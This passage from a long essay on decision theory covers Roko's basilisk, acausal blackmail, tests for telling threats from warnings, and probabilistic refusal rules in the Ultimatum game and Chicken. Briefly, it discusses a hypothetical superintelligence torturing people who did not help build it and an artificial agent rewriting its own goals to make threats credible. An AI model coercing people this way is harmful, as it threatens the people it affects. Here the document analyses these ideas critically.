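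People who still fear the basilisk answer that the possibilities aren't equally likely. An AI that wants to exist comes to mind more easily than one that punishes its own supporters, and far more people have heard of it. It may be true that *a* and *b* don't cancel exactly. When *T* is enormous, even a tiny difference between them can outweigh *C*, so the possibility of rival AIs can't reassure someone who is willing to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. But such a person needs to know whether *a* or *b* is larger, and nobody has good evidence about that, because a story's popularity among humans is only weak evidence of what a superintelligence will do.

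### "Rational agents ignore blackmail threats"

Yudkowsky also has a reply based on his own decision theory. In a Reddit comment quoted by RationalWiki, he said that the theories he had helped to develop "say that rational agents ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)". If people ignore the basilisk, it has no reason to punish them, so they are right to ignore it.

In 2010 he had been more careful. In his angry reply to Roko, he gave the same rule as in his comments on Armstrong's guard: accept trades that benefit both sides and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". But he asked readers to treat the rule as obvious until someone could prove it. Nobody has since published a general proof, or shown formally which versions of LDT give in to blackmail and under what conditions.

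The claim on Reddit is also too strong for FDT, because the condition from Mechanical Blackmail applies here. If the torture would be a million times as bad as losing the money, a follower of FDT should refuse only if the AI would punish fewer than one refuser in a million. LDT can't supply that figure, which has to come from reasons to think that the AI would not waste effort on punishment, or that people who refuse are no more likely to suffer than people who obey.

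The AI may also be like the blackmailer who can't tell refusers from payers. An AI that reconstructed the early twenty-first century from bank records could see who had donated, but perhaps not who had refused on principle and who had never decided. If it expected enough of the non-donors to respond to a real threat, it might punish all of them. Dave could reply to his machine that a simulation too crude to predict his refusal isn't him. That reply is less comforting here, because an AI built within a person's lifetime could punish the original.

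A critic of Bensinger's post argued that humans can't reliably commit themselves to anything, and that the AI could equally well commit itself to ignore their commitments. Bensinger granted that people don't follow any decision theory consistently, and that some would probably give in to acausal blackmail, as some do to ordinary blackmail. He claimed only that Roko had not shown that reason requires people to give in, or that human nature makes it inevitable. That is enough to reject Roko's argument, but it does not show that a policy of refusal would keep everyone safe.

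Some people who have discussed the basilisk at length say that every objection they have seen can be answered, and that even a 1% chance of torture by a superintelligence would be worth preventing. They are right that no single objection is decisive. But the argument needs all its premises, so it can fail even if each premise is hard to refute. And a 1% chance of torture is a reason to help build the AI only if helping would reduce that chance.

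### Reasons that need no special decision theory

Most of the case against the basilisk would remain if LDT were false. An AI that follows CDT has no motive to punish people for the past. The objection about rival machines rests on ordinary probability, and so does the point that people who can't tell a real punisher from a harmless AI will behave the same way towards both.

The value of one person's help is also smaller than the argument suggests. The writer Charlie Stross observed that if an early AI improves itself through many generations, people alive today contribute only very indirectly to the final one. He compared blaming them for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. This makes *B* small for almost everyone, although an AI that gave up nothing by torturing people might still not care.

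For people who expect to die before the AI exists, the threat depends on the AI simulating them. RationalWiki doubts that even a superintelligence could recover enough information to rebuild a particular person long after her death. A person threatened this way may also regard the simulation as somebody else, in which case she could still pity it, but the threat would not make her fear for herself.

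Yudkowsky's simplest objection was that a friendly AI, the kind Roko described, had about zero probability of torturing people for not having helped it. He said that if he ever expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different one. This objection removes the reason well-meaning donors were supposed to be the ones in danger, though it doesn't rule out a hostile AI that does the same thing.

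The AI also has a practical reason not to punish. The people best placed to foresee its behaviour are those deciding whether to build it, and if they could see that it would torture them, many would try to stop it. Then *h*<sub>1</sub> would be lower than *h*<sub>0</sub>, and a policy of punishment would delay the AI's creation even if punishing people used none of its resources. Roko reacted this way when he asked the institute to change its design to one that could not threaten the people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

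## A mortgage, a boulder and a tax: telling threats from ordinary consequences

Yudkowsky's rule of ignoring blackmail but accepting trades that benefit both sides needs a test to tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a robber and a drug company could both offer people the choice "your money or your life". Lenders warn that they will repossess a house if they aren't paid, landlords that they will evict a tenant, and tax authorities that they will empty a bank account, yet few people think it rational to ignore them.

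### What the other party would do anyway

Proponents of LDT have suggested several ways to tell a threat from what Schelling called a warning:

- Influence test: would the party do the harmful thing even if this could not influence anyone? If so, it is giving a warning.
- Cost test: would doing the harmful thing leave the party worse off than if it had never spoken? If not, it is giving a warning.
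- History test: did somebody make this party willing to do harm in order to put pressure on people? If so, it is making a threat, even if it now wants to do the harm for its own sake.

Suppose a borrower stops paying while he still owes $200,000. If the house would sell for $150,000 and repossessing it costs $20,000, the lender gains $130,000 by taking it, and would do so even if no other borrower heard about it. Similarly, a landlord evicts a tenant who doesn't pay so that he can rent the flat to someone who will. The lender and the landlord are both giving warnings, and a follower of LDT pays them.

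If the house would sell for only $15,000, the lender loses $5,000 by repossessing it. A lender who repossesses it anyway is probably trying to frighten other borrowers, which makes this a threat by both the influence test and the cost test. But the borrower still has a good reason to pay, because a lender who foresaw that he would refuse to pay would not have lent him the money. He is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city. So even a correct test for threats would not always settle whether to refuse.

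| Case | Influence test | Cost test | Common intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer whose program would ruin her too | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Lender who would gain by taking the house | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Lender who would lose by taking the house | Threat | Threat | Warning |
| Landlord with another tenant waiting | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Boulder that nobody pushed | No threat | Does not apply | No threat |
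| Café that will pour away an unsold coffee | Threat | Warning | Ordinary trade |
| Boxed machine that can torture copies at no cost | Threat | Warning | Threat |
| Man who enjoys blowing up cars | Warning | Warning | Threat |

The influence test wrongly counts some ordinary pricing as a threat. Suppose the café staff have already poured a coffee that no other customer wants, and will throw it away unless you pay. They gain nothing by throwing it away except the chance to make people pay, so by this test they are threatening you. By the same test, nineteenth-century railway companies were threatening their passengers if, as one forum commenter says, they fitted uncomfortable benches in third class so that people would buy second-class tickets. Many people resent that kind of pricing, but few would call it blackmail.

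The cost test gives the right answer in the café, because throwing the coffee away leaves the staff no worse off than if they had said nothing. For the same reason, it fails when the punisher loses nothing by punishing. If Armstrong's boxed machine can torture copies of its guard without using any resources, doing so leaves it no worse off than if it had stayed silent, but it is plainly making a threat.

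A man who enjoys blowing up cars, and would blow up yours anyway, asks for $10,000 to leave it alone. Most people would call this blackmail, but neither test counts it as a threat. If he really would blow up the car even knowing you would never pay, refusing protects nobody, and paying makes sense if the car is worth more than $10,000.

The history test covers people who acquire such tastes on purpose. If targets pay anyone who enjoys doing harm, a threatener has a reason to make himself enjoy it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss an artificial agent that can do this by rewriting its own goals. It could give itself such a strong dislike of breaking its word that it would rather carry out a threat than back down. By the history test this is still a threat, because the agent changed its goals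 in order to influence others. But Miller and his co-authors assume only that other agents can partly observe its goals, so a target who can see what the agent wants now may have no way to learn why.

We also have to apply the history test to the right party. A bailiff is willing to evict people because his employer pays him to, so we should check whether the employer would want the flat back anyway.

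### Harm compared with what?

Withholding a coffee harms you only if you would otherwise have had it. So to call something a threat, we need a default, meaning an account of what would have happened without the demand.

The most influential account of coercion comes from the 1969 essay "Coercion" by Nozick, who also introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem. Roughly, one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes an act less attractive, so that the other avoids the act partly to avoid the consequence. To tell threats from offers, Nozick compares the consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Someone walking down the street normally keeps both her money and her health, so a robber who makes her choose between them is threatening her. People don't normally receive free holidays, so a travel agent who gives holidays only to paying customers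 is making an offer.

"Expected" can mean either what we predict or what people ought to do, and Nozick gives a case in which the two meanings lead to different answers. A slave owner who regularly beats his slave says one day that he will skip the usual beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick uses whichever default the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

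The case shows that LDT can't simply borrow Nozick's account. The owner would beat the slave anyway, so by the influence test he is giving a warning. If the beatings would continue no matter how the slave was known to respond, he would gain nothing by refusing. Nozick is asking whether the slave is coerced, and he surely is. But a follower of LDT needs to know whether refusing would make such demands rarer, which can't be worked out from a moral default.

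Philosophers also disagree about which default to use. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a poorer offer. Michael Gorr would always use the default the recipient prefers. But customers would prefer free electricity, so by that standard a company that cuts off people who don't pay is coercing them. Alan Wertheimer measures harm against what the recipient ought to have, which often depends on her rights. By his standard, the electricity company and the café are not making threats, because nobody has a right to their goods without paying.

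This works only if both sides agree about who has a right to what. *Are Markets Coercive?* recounts the legal theorist Robert Hale's 1923 argument that a property right is a right to exclude others, backed by the state's threat of force. Someone who accepts his argument can say that the café keeps its coffee from her by threatening to call the police. Miller and his co-authors face the same difficulty when they consider an artificial agent that makes itself hate giving in to blackmail. The agent's designer would have to distinguish a player who refuses to split $100 unless he gets $80 from a barista who refuses to hand over a latte without the required $3.95, and Miller and his co-authors don't know exactly how to do this.

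In 2010 participants in an online discussion tried to define blackmail for use in decision theory. The first proposal was that a blackmailer leaves his victim only options that are worse for her than the default, in which he makes no demand, and that he prefers one of them to the default. In a trade, by contrast, both parties do better than the default. The proposer objected that once someone has made a demand, the default is no longer possible, so it isn't obvious why it should matter to the decision.

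Participants tried to define the default in several ways:

- It could be whatever takes the other party least effort. Leaving your car alone takes no effort and neither does keeping food from you, so a bomber makes threats and a grocer doesn't.
- It could be what the other party would do if he thought you could not respond to incentives. But then we have to say what he thinks you do respond to, and there is no obvious answer.
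- It could be what people ordinarily expect of one another. If a man will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000, this looks like blackmail, because people expect him to help for nothing.

In the pond case, whether the demand is a threat can also depend on the speaker's character. A decent man would rescue the child even with no hope of payment, so by the influence test his demand for $1,000 is a threat. The same demand is an offer if it comes from someone who cares nothing for children and would otherwise walk past. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering lives, because the city expects the firefighters to work and the union expects the city to pay them properly.

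Another suggestion is to consider what a response encourages, which avoids the need for a default. Paying blackmailers encourages them to look for more secrets, while buying food encourages people to grow it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a similar distinction and applies it to the law. If an egoist would leave strangers in danger, a law that punishes him for failing to help is technically extortion. But such laws benefit the average person, which may be why most people accept them.

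The proposer suspected that "blackmail" might be only the feeling of having unconsciously worked out that it would be better not to cooperate, rather than a property of the situation. If so, the rule "ignore blackmail" leaves the hard part, identifying blackmail, to intuition. This seems largely right, but it damages LDT less than it might appear to, because a follower of FDT doesn't need the word "threat" if she can estimate how her policy affects the demands she receives. If she can't, the rule gives her very little help.

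### Boulders and delegates

A recent proponent of LDT advised treating even a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. He argued that people who ignore what goes on inside a threatener will have far fewer stones thrown at them.

A critic argued that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards his car, just as he should for a charging animal that is too stupid to predict him. If so, anyone who wants something from a follower of LDT has a reason to become as much like a boulder as possible, by never predicting the follower's decision or reacting to it.

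The proponent replied that he had used "stone" to mean a player with fixed behaviour in a game whose payoffs are known. The number of boulders that fall naturally doesn't depend on how drivers decide, so a follower of LDT swerves to avoid them. She refuses to swerve only if somebody sent the boulder, or turned himself into one, because he expected some drivers to give way. She then refuses whether or not he had followers of LDT in mind.

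The distinction is sound, and people outside this debate draw it too. In discussing legal responsibility, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that coercion becomes more useful if courts readily excuse people who give in to it, whereas a storm doesn't become more likely if courts excuse people who do wrong to escape it.

Still, the reply is too strong for FDT. Suppose that swerving does $500 of damage to the car and a collision would cost the driver $1,000,000. Let *s* be the share of the boulders facing drivers who swerve that somebody has sent, and suppose the senders never bother drivers who are known not to swerve. A driver who never swerves then meets only the natural ones, so for every boulder that a swerving driver meets, he meets 1 − *s*. As in Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if mistakes are rare enough, which here means when

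$$(1-s)\times \$1{,}000{,}000 < \$500, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > 99.95\%.$$

If even one boulder in a thousand is natural, and the driver can't tell which, he should swerve for all of them. An agent that can disguise its threats as natural hazards will therefore get what it wants whenever the harm is enormous and the demand is small.

Hiding behind a delegate is a harder case. A company may tell its customer-service staff to send complaining customers away and never pass a call to a manager, so the customer argues with someone who has no power to offer her anything. Another defender of LDT answered that the relevant agent is whoever sent the delegate and collects the benefit, and that an agent that acts like a rock for a single meeting but keeps the winnings is still an agent. This is a good answer in the company's case, because the customer knows who employs the staff and can decide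 how to treat company and staff together.

Threats are harder to tell from ordinary consequences when the sender has disappeared. An agent might build a machine whose only aim is to make you pay, and then shut itself down permanently. A defender of LDT said that this machine is either someone's tool or part of a hostile natural environment, and that a person who can't tell which has been deceived about the game, which is a problem for every decision theory. That is true, but the problem is worse for LDT. A follower of CDT who sees a boulder needs to know only where it is heading and how fast, while a follower of LDT also needs to know who sent it, if anyone did, and whether they would have sent it if drivers like her never swerved.

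The critic also asked for a version of LDT precise enough to derive these results mathematically, and nobody in the discussion could provide one. It is unclear what such a derivation would show. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious solution. The threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat, but it seems just as plausible that the target would foresee the threatener's commitment to carry out the threat and give in.

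### Taxes and prison

A tax authority that seizes unpaid tax from someone's bank account gets the money it wanted, so it would do this even if nobody else heard about it. Imprisoning the person costs money and brings in no revenue. According to the influence test, a letter that mentions both may therefore contain a warning about seizure and a threat of prison.

The proponent who discussed stones conceded that taxes look somewhat like threats, but thought people should still pay them because everyone benefits from a working government. He also said that anyone who finds her taxes unfair can move to another country. A commenter pointed out that Americans owe tax to the United States even if they live abroad. His argument that everyone benefits is stronger. If a citizen's choice settles what everyone who reasons as she does will do, she could lose the public services she wants by refusing to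 pay. She then has the same reason to pay as the twin in the separate room had to cooperate. But this argument depends on her getting good value for her taxes, and people disagree about that, as they do about how to divide anything fairly.

Criminal punishment is the hardest case for these tests, because one prison sentence can serve several purposes. Prison stops a burglar from breaking into houses while he is locked up, and the state would want this even if no other burglar ever heard of it. Any extra years that serve only to deter people are a threat. The proponent accepted that a society of smarter people would still lock up dangerous people, but thought that punishment meant purely as a deterrent would not work in such a society.

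Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a clever person living today shouldn't ignore the threat of prison, because the state has a reason to punish him as an example to others, whatever he decides. Suppose that keeping a thief in prison costs $50,000 and that hearing about his sentence stops ten other people from each stealing $10,000. The state then gains $50,000 by punishing him even if he was always going to steal, so refusing to be deterred doesn't protect him, just as it wouldn't protect him from a mafia that profits from looking ruthless.

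The proponent replied that if most people were smart, they would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly instead of giving in to it. This may be true of unfair laws, but it doesn't answer the objection. Most people want theft to be rare, so a society of LDT followers might well choose to punish thieves. The punishments would be worth carrying out only if members were bad at predicting one another, or if the society included some people who respond only to punishment.

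The example also shows that it matters whether the influence test counts influence on the target alone or on anyone. The state would punish the thief even if it could not influence him, but perhaps not if it could not influence anyone. If we count only influence on the target, the state is giving a warning, but so is a gangster who burns down a shop to frighten the rest of the street. If we count influence on anyone, both are making threats, so the test fails to distinguish the state from the gangster under either wording.

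A moral default does separate the court from the gangster. The philosopher William Edmundson argues that a state which justly punishes wrongdoers doesn't make them worse off than they ought to be, so on a moral account of coercion its laws are not coercive. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* objects that a state can use the same police and prisons for good and bad purposes, so we need a word for the technique regardless of who uses it. The technique matters more than the justification when an agent is deciding whether to refuse. If the court and the gangster both reliably punish people who don't pay, and both benefit from making an example of them, a follower of FDT who can't change this pays both.

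## Dividing ten dollars: giving in just rarely enough

A target can also give in some of the time. Proponents of LDT recommend this for many demands, and they usually explain it with the Ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. An experimenter offers $10 to two strangers, who play only once. One of them, the proposer, suggests a split. If the other, the responder, accepts it, both receive their shares. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

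The game models bargaining in which neither side can go elsewhere. *Ultimatum Game*, an online article about LDT's approach to it, gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so any price in between benefits both. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of the $3,000 gain, like a proposer who offers $1 out of $10.

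A responder who follows CDT accepts $1, because the alternative is nothing. One who follows EDT accepts it too, since once the offer is made, rejecting it would only be bad news. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9. Selten's subgame perfection supports the same prediction, because it rules out any plan to reject money that the responder would rather take once it is offered.

People don't play this way. According to *Ultimatum Game*, 85% of proposers offer at least $4, and only about a fifth of responders accept $1. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected an offer of 30% of the money. Responders accept $2 much more often if they know that the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more. A simple dislike of unequal shares can't explain that difference.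 Responders may be trying to influence what proposers choose, or they may just resent a proposer who could have been more generous.

### From flat refusal to a roll of the dice

An LDT responder takes into account that the proposer may have predicted his answer. If the proposer follows CDT and can predict him perfectly, he can get $9 by rejecting anything less. But if both follow LDT, each can hold out for $9, and if both do, they get nothing.

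A more modest policy is to accept $5 or more and reject everything below. The proposer then does best by offering exactly $5. But the policy makes no allowance for honest disagreement about what is fair. If the responder thinks his fair share is $5 and the proposer offers $4.99 because she thinks that is fair, they lose the whole $10.

In *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction, Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation that teaches its children a gentler rule. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would get $5 on average, the same as from a fair offer, so the slightly lower probability means she would do better to offer $5. If she offers $1 and keeps $9, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

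For the general rule, let *S* be the share the proposer demands for herself, *F* the share the responder considers fair for her, and *D* her disagreement outcome, meaning what she gets if there is no deal. If he accepts with probability *p*, her demand is worth less to her than a fair one when

$$pS+(1-p)D<F,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\frac{F-D}{S-D}.$$

In the Ultimatum game, *D* is zero. The table compares the rule with the acceptance rates that *Ultimatum Game* reports for human responders. We can calculate the last column from those rates.

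| Offer to responder | Acceptance probability must be below | Responder's average gain under the rule | Human responders who accept | Proposer's average gain from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | No limit | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | Just under $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | Just under $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) | Just under $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | Just under $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

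People follow the rule quite closely at $4 but reject lower offers much more often than it prescribes. Responders who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check their first intuition, accepted $4 about 92% of the time. That is too lenient by Yudkowsky's standard, because a proposer who offered them $4 would average $5.52, more than the $5 from an even split.

The acceptance probability has to be slightly below the limit because a proposer who gets $5 on average either way has no reason to be fair. Arbital suggests accepting an offer of *q* dollars with probability (5/(10 − *q*))<sup>1.01</sup>. The exponent makes the proposer's average fall gently, from $5 for an even split to about $4.99 if she offers $4 and $4.97 if she offers $1. The children in *planecrash* learn to refuse unfair offers only as often as needed to remove the profit, and not as retaliation,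 because an unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

Being greedier doesn't help the responder. In the comments on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that restates the rule, one reader asked why a responder shouldn't announce that he will accept with a probability equal to the square of the share he is offered. The proposer would then do best by offering two thirds of the money, which the responder would accept four times in nine, for an average of only $2.96.

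Another commenter objected that the dice can't get the responder a better offer than a fixed minimum of $5 would, and that an over-optimistic proposer may even make a low offer hoping for a lucky roll. Both points are correct, but the responder uses the dice to lose less when the proposer offers him less than he thinks fair.

The proposer also has to know the responder's policy without being able to predict the roll. If she doesn't know the policy, rejecting $4 just loses him $4. But if she could foresee each roll, she could offer $1 whenever he was going to accept it and $5 otherwise, and would average more than $7. An artificial agent that rolls its dice with a predictable program can be exploited this way if the other side has a copy of its code.

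### Paying a blackmailer 99.9% of the time

The rule shows that a follower of LDT can resist threats without always refusing them. For the mechanical blackmailer, the fair outcome is that she sends no letter and gains nothing. She demands $1,000 and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so the limit on the victim's probability of paying is $1,000,000/$1,001,000, or about 99.9%. She needed the same share of payers before it was worth threatening a mixed group.

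A victim who pays slightly less often than that leaves her with no reason to threaten him. If she threatens him by mistake, he loses about $2,000 on average, whereas someone who always refuses loses $1,000,000. This answers much of Schwarz's complaint that refusing is insane, but not all of it. About once in a thousand letters, the victim still has to ruin himself when he could pay instead, with the letter already in his hand.

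The blackmailer must also be able to tell someone who pays 99.8% of the time from someone who always pays. A cautious victim could leave a wider margin by paying 90% of the time. Threatening him would then cost her $99,100 on average, but each mistaken letter would cost him about $100,900.

Arbital applies the rule to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players have nuclear weapons. Each gets $2 if both cooperate, an extortioner who gets her way receives $3 and the other player nothing, and a nuclear strike costs each of them $100. Arbital suggests giving in 98.8% of the time and launching otherwise, so that the extortioner averages $1.76, less than the $2 from mutual cooperation. A driver in a game of Chicken can use the same calculation to decide how often to swerve, but it requires knowing the other party's payoffs.

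A small margin may not be enough if other people are easier targets. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, so the proposer averages $4.90 from them, but a few "doves" accept it with 90% probability, so she averages $6.30 from them. If she can't tell them apart, offering $3 earns her more than an even split once more than one responder in 14 is a dove. The others must then reject $3 more often to protect themselves, which may be one reason why real people are so harsh about low offers. If more than five in seven people would accept $3 for certain, proposers would still offer it even if everyone else always refused.

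### An older version without dice

Yudkowsky published the underlying idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In its example, two agents who can read each other's code play a prisoner's dilemma four times. They score 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. One offers to cooperate three times and defect once if the other always cooperates. The agent making the offer would then score 14 and the other would score 9.

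He would gain by accepting, since 9 is more than 8. But if he accepted, everyone who could read his code would offer him the same deal. Yudkowsky's principle is that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own.

This leaves room for compromise. Suppose he thinks 12 each is fair, while she honestly believes the fair outcome is 11 for him and 13 for her. If he agreed to her division, he would reward people for having convenient ideas about fairness. But he can safely accept 10 for himself and 11 for her, because she then gets less than if she had agreed to 12 each. Both would be better off than with 8.

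This compromise wastes value, since other outcomes would be better for both. Stuart Armstrong, who also devised the boxed machine's threat, had already proved that no bargaining method can always avoid waste and also give people no reason to lie about what they want. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful compromise in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Of the two bargainers here, he would get 11 instead of 10 and she would get 12 instead of 11, so both would prefer it.

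The weakness of Armstrong's method is that each side decides only what the other gets, so it can lower the other's share without losing anything. One commenter described "pirates", agents that want as much as possible for themselves and, when their own share is unaffected, as little as possible for everyone else. Under Yudkowsky's method, a pirate that claims too much always loses something.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized the idea in Yudkowsky's 2013 post by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The post doesn't include the dice, which are useful in games like the Ultimatum game, where the responder can only accept or reject the offer.

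### What is a fair share?

By Schelling's definition, the responder is making a threat too. Rejecting $4 leaves him $4 poorer, and he would do it only to influence proposers. A proposer who ignored all threats would offer him $1 regardless. LDT's supporters can defend his refusal and condemn her offer only if they have an independent standard of what each should get.

One candidate is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the parties could join. With two parties, each gets what it would have had alone plus half the gain from cooperating. In the Ultimatum game this is $5 each. If two people earn $12 together, and the work costs one of them $3 in effort and the other $1, they gain $8, so the first should receive $7 and the second $5. But dividing the money in proportion to effort, $9 to $3, also sounds fair.

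*Unifying Bargaining*, a series of online posts, argues that the Shapley value and several other well-known standards are closely related. One post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, criticises these standards for rewarding threats. They set the final shares by imagining a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, and threats help a side win.

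The example of Alice and her button shows how serious this is. She and Bob have $10,000 each, and she can destroy all of his money at a cost of $500 to herself. If she pressed the button in the imagined contest, she would finish with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. The two-person version of this standard gives each of them half of the $20,000 they actually have, then transfers an amount equal to half of her $9,500 lead from Bob to Alice. By our calculation, Bob would "fairly" owe her $4,750 for leaving him alone. A follower of LDT who used this standard would pay Alice in full every time.

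The ROSE value, which grew out of the same series in 2022, is an attempt to fix this. Players' shares under it stay the same even if they are given buttons that destroy one another's payoffs. But one reader objected that a baker who has already made a loaf, and would otherwise throw it away, could charge only a cent for it. The baker gains nothing by withholding the loaf, so the ROSE value treats his refusal much as it treats Alice's button. He can still cover his costs by agreeing a price before he starts baking, because at that point he would rather not bake than work for nothing. The ROSE value's designer has acknowledged that some conditional threats still work against it.

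Nobody has derived a standard of fairness from LDT itself. Arbital argues for the rule on the grounds that an agent gains nothing by claiming more or less than others think it deserves, so agents have a reason to settle on a shared standard if they can find one. The rule protects them from people who lie about what is fair, but not from people who lie about their own payoffs. If the buyer convinces the seller that the used car is worth only $6,000 to him, $5,500 looks like an even split, and the seller accepts it with certainty. The buyer then gains $2,500 instead of the $1,500 he would have gained from an honest even split.

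### When both sides think they deserve more

Suppose each player sincerely believes that he or she deserves $6. The proposer offers $4, which would leave her with $6. The responder thinks she should have only $4, so he accepts with a probability just below 4/6. On average, she gets just under $4, he gets just under $2.67, and about a third of the money is lost. Armstrong's method would have given each of them $4.

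The proposer could avoid the loss by offering $6, which would give her $4 for certain. But that would reward responders for claiming more than she considers fair. If she also follows the rule, she will offer $6 only with a probability low enough that the responder doesn't gain by claiming it.

The loss grows quickly the more the players disagree. If both think they deserve $5.50, they lose about 18% of the money, and if both think they deserve $9, they lose about 89%. One critic of the rule thought that real disputes, which involve many issues at once, could turn out almost as badly as if nobody ever gave in. People could reduce the loss by adjusting their ideas of fairness after repeated rejections, as the children in *planecrash* do. The critic doubted that this was safe, because a stubborn opponent could teach them to expect less. The proponent who discussed stones agreed that adults dealing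 with strangers probably shouldn't adjust, and certainly not towards an unequal split.

Even two very intelligent agents can waste money this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) points out that a strategy can be the best one available to an agent that is unsure about its opponent and still lead to an outcome that both regret. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) treats incompatible demands between early, highly capable AI systems as a serious risk because such systems may be powerful without being good at bargaining.

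### A proposer who can try again

The rule works badly if the proposer can make a second offer. Suppose the responder has decided to accept nothing less than an even split after rejecting one unfair offer. The proposer opens by demanding $9. The responder accepts a little over half the time, and when he doesn't, she offers $5 and he takes it. On average, she gets about $7 and he gets about $3.

He does even worse if he judges every offer separately. She can then demand $9, $8, $7 and $6 in turn before settling for $5. Working backwards from the last offer, we find that she averages about $8.33 and leaves him $1.67.

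This went wrong because her disagreement outcome, *D* in the formula, is no longer zero. After a rejection she can still get $5. With *D* equal to *F*, the probability of accepting has to be zero, so he should reject every unfair offer until she has no more to make. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2013. If a buyer insists on an unfairly low price, a merchant might respond by selling him only half as many paperclips at that price. This does no good if the buyer can get the same deal next door, because he then gets all his paperclips for less than a fair total.

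The proponent who discussed stones advised rejecting any first offer from a proposer who is likely to return with a better one. The responder should then explain the rule and that there will be no more offers if he rolls the dice and rejects the next one. Or he can haggle until she makes her best offer and roll the dice only then.

Both suggestions require the responder to know which offer is final. A proposer may have an honest reason to come back, such as losing her other buyer or learning that the goods are worth more than she thought. A responder who refuses to renegotiate loses good deals. If he does renegotiate, he has to tell new information from a bargaining tactic, and the participants in the discussion found no reliable rule for doing so.

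### No rule wins against everyone

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a variant of the game to argue that no decision rule does best against every opponent. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the total is $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named; otherwise, both get nothing. One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it.

If a decision rule's followers always ask for $1 when they play the rock, the rock gets $9 from each of them. But when two followers play each other, they can't both average more than $5. So the rock does better against a follower of the rule than another follower does.

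Now suppose the followers sometimes ask the rock for more than $1. Whenever they do, they get nothing, so they average less than someone who always asks for $1. A follower of Yudkowsky's rule who treated the rock as an unfair proposer would average about 56 cents.

Some readers replied that this is just a "no free lunch" theorem. For any decision-making program, someone can construct a world where its choices are predicted and punished. The post's author accepted the comparison, but thought many people had believed LDT was an exception because its followers could always imitate any agent that was doing better.

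Other readers appealed to the fact that Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims to fair problems, in which only the agent's behaviour matters. A follower of LDT might take $1 from a natural rock, just as nobody should refuse a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But he would not take it from a person who had turned herself into a rock to get $9. The payoff then depends on where the behaviour came from, so the problem isn't fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. The author answered that playing against a follower of LDT is a reasonable problem, and that it would be odd for LDT's supporters to exclude it.

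The argument refutes the claim that followers of LDT do best in every situation, but it doesn't show that anyone should build a rock instead. If other players knew that a designer had made the rock to exploit them, they would refuse just often enough to keep its average payoff below $5. The rock would get its $9 only from players who mistook it for a natural one.

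## Two drivers who both refuse to swerve: races to commit first

Someone who turns herself into a rock to exploit other people is in trouble if the other player has done the same. Game theorists study this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Mikhail Samin, the proponent of LDT who discussed stones, gives these payoffs in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*:

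| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | Both get −100 | You get 5, other driver gets −1 |
| You swerve | You get −1, other driver gets 5 | Both get 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so there are two stable outcomes, and each driver prefers a different one. If the drivers can talk beforehand, they can toss a coin to decide who swerves. This gives each of them 2 on average, which Samin takes as the fair share.

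One driver can get more than 2 by throwing her steering wheel out the window while the other is watching. If the other driver follows CDT or EDT, he swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 100, and she gets 5.

Samin applies the rule from the Ultimatum game, which is to give in just rarely enough that the demand doesn't pay. If the target swerves with probability *p*, the aggressor does worse than her fair share when

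$$5p-100(1-p)<2,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\frac{102}{105}\approx 97.1\%.$$

If a target swerves 97% of the time, she gets 1.85 on average, which is less than she would have got by tossing the coin. When he meets her anyway, he loses about 4 on average, while someone who never swerved would lose 100.

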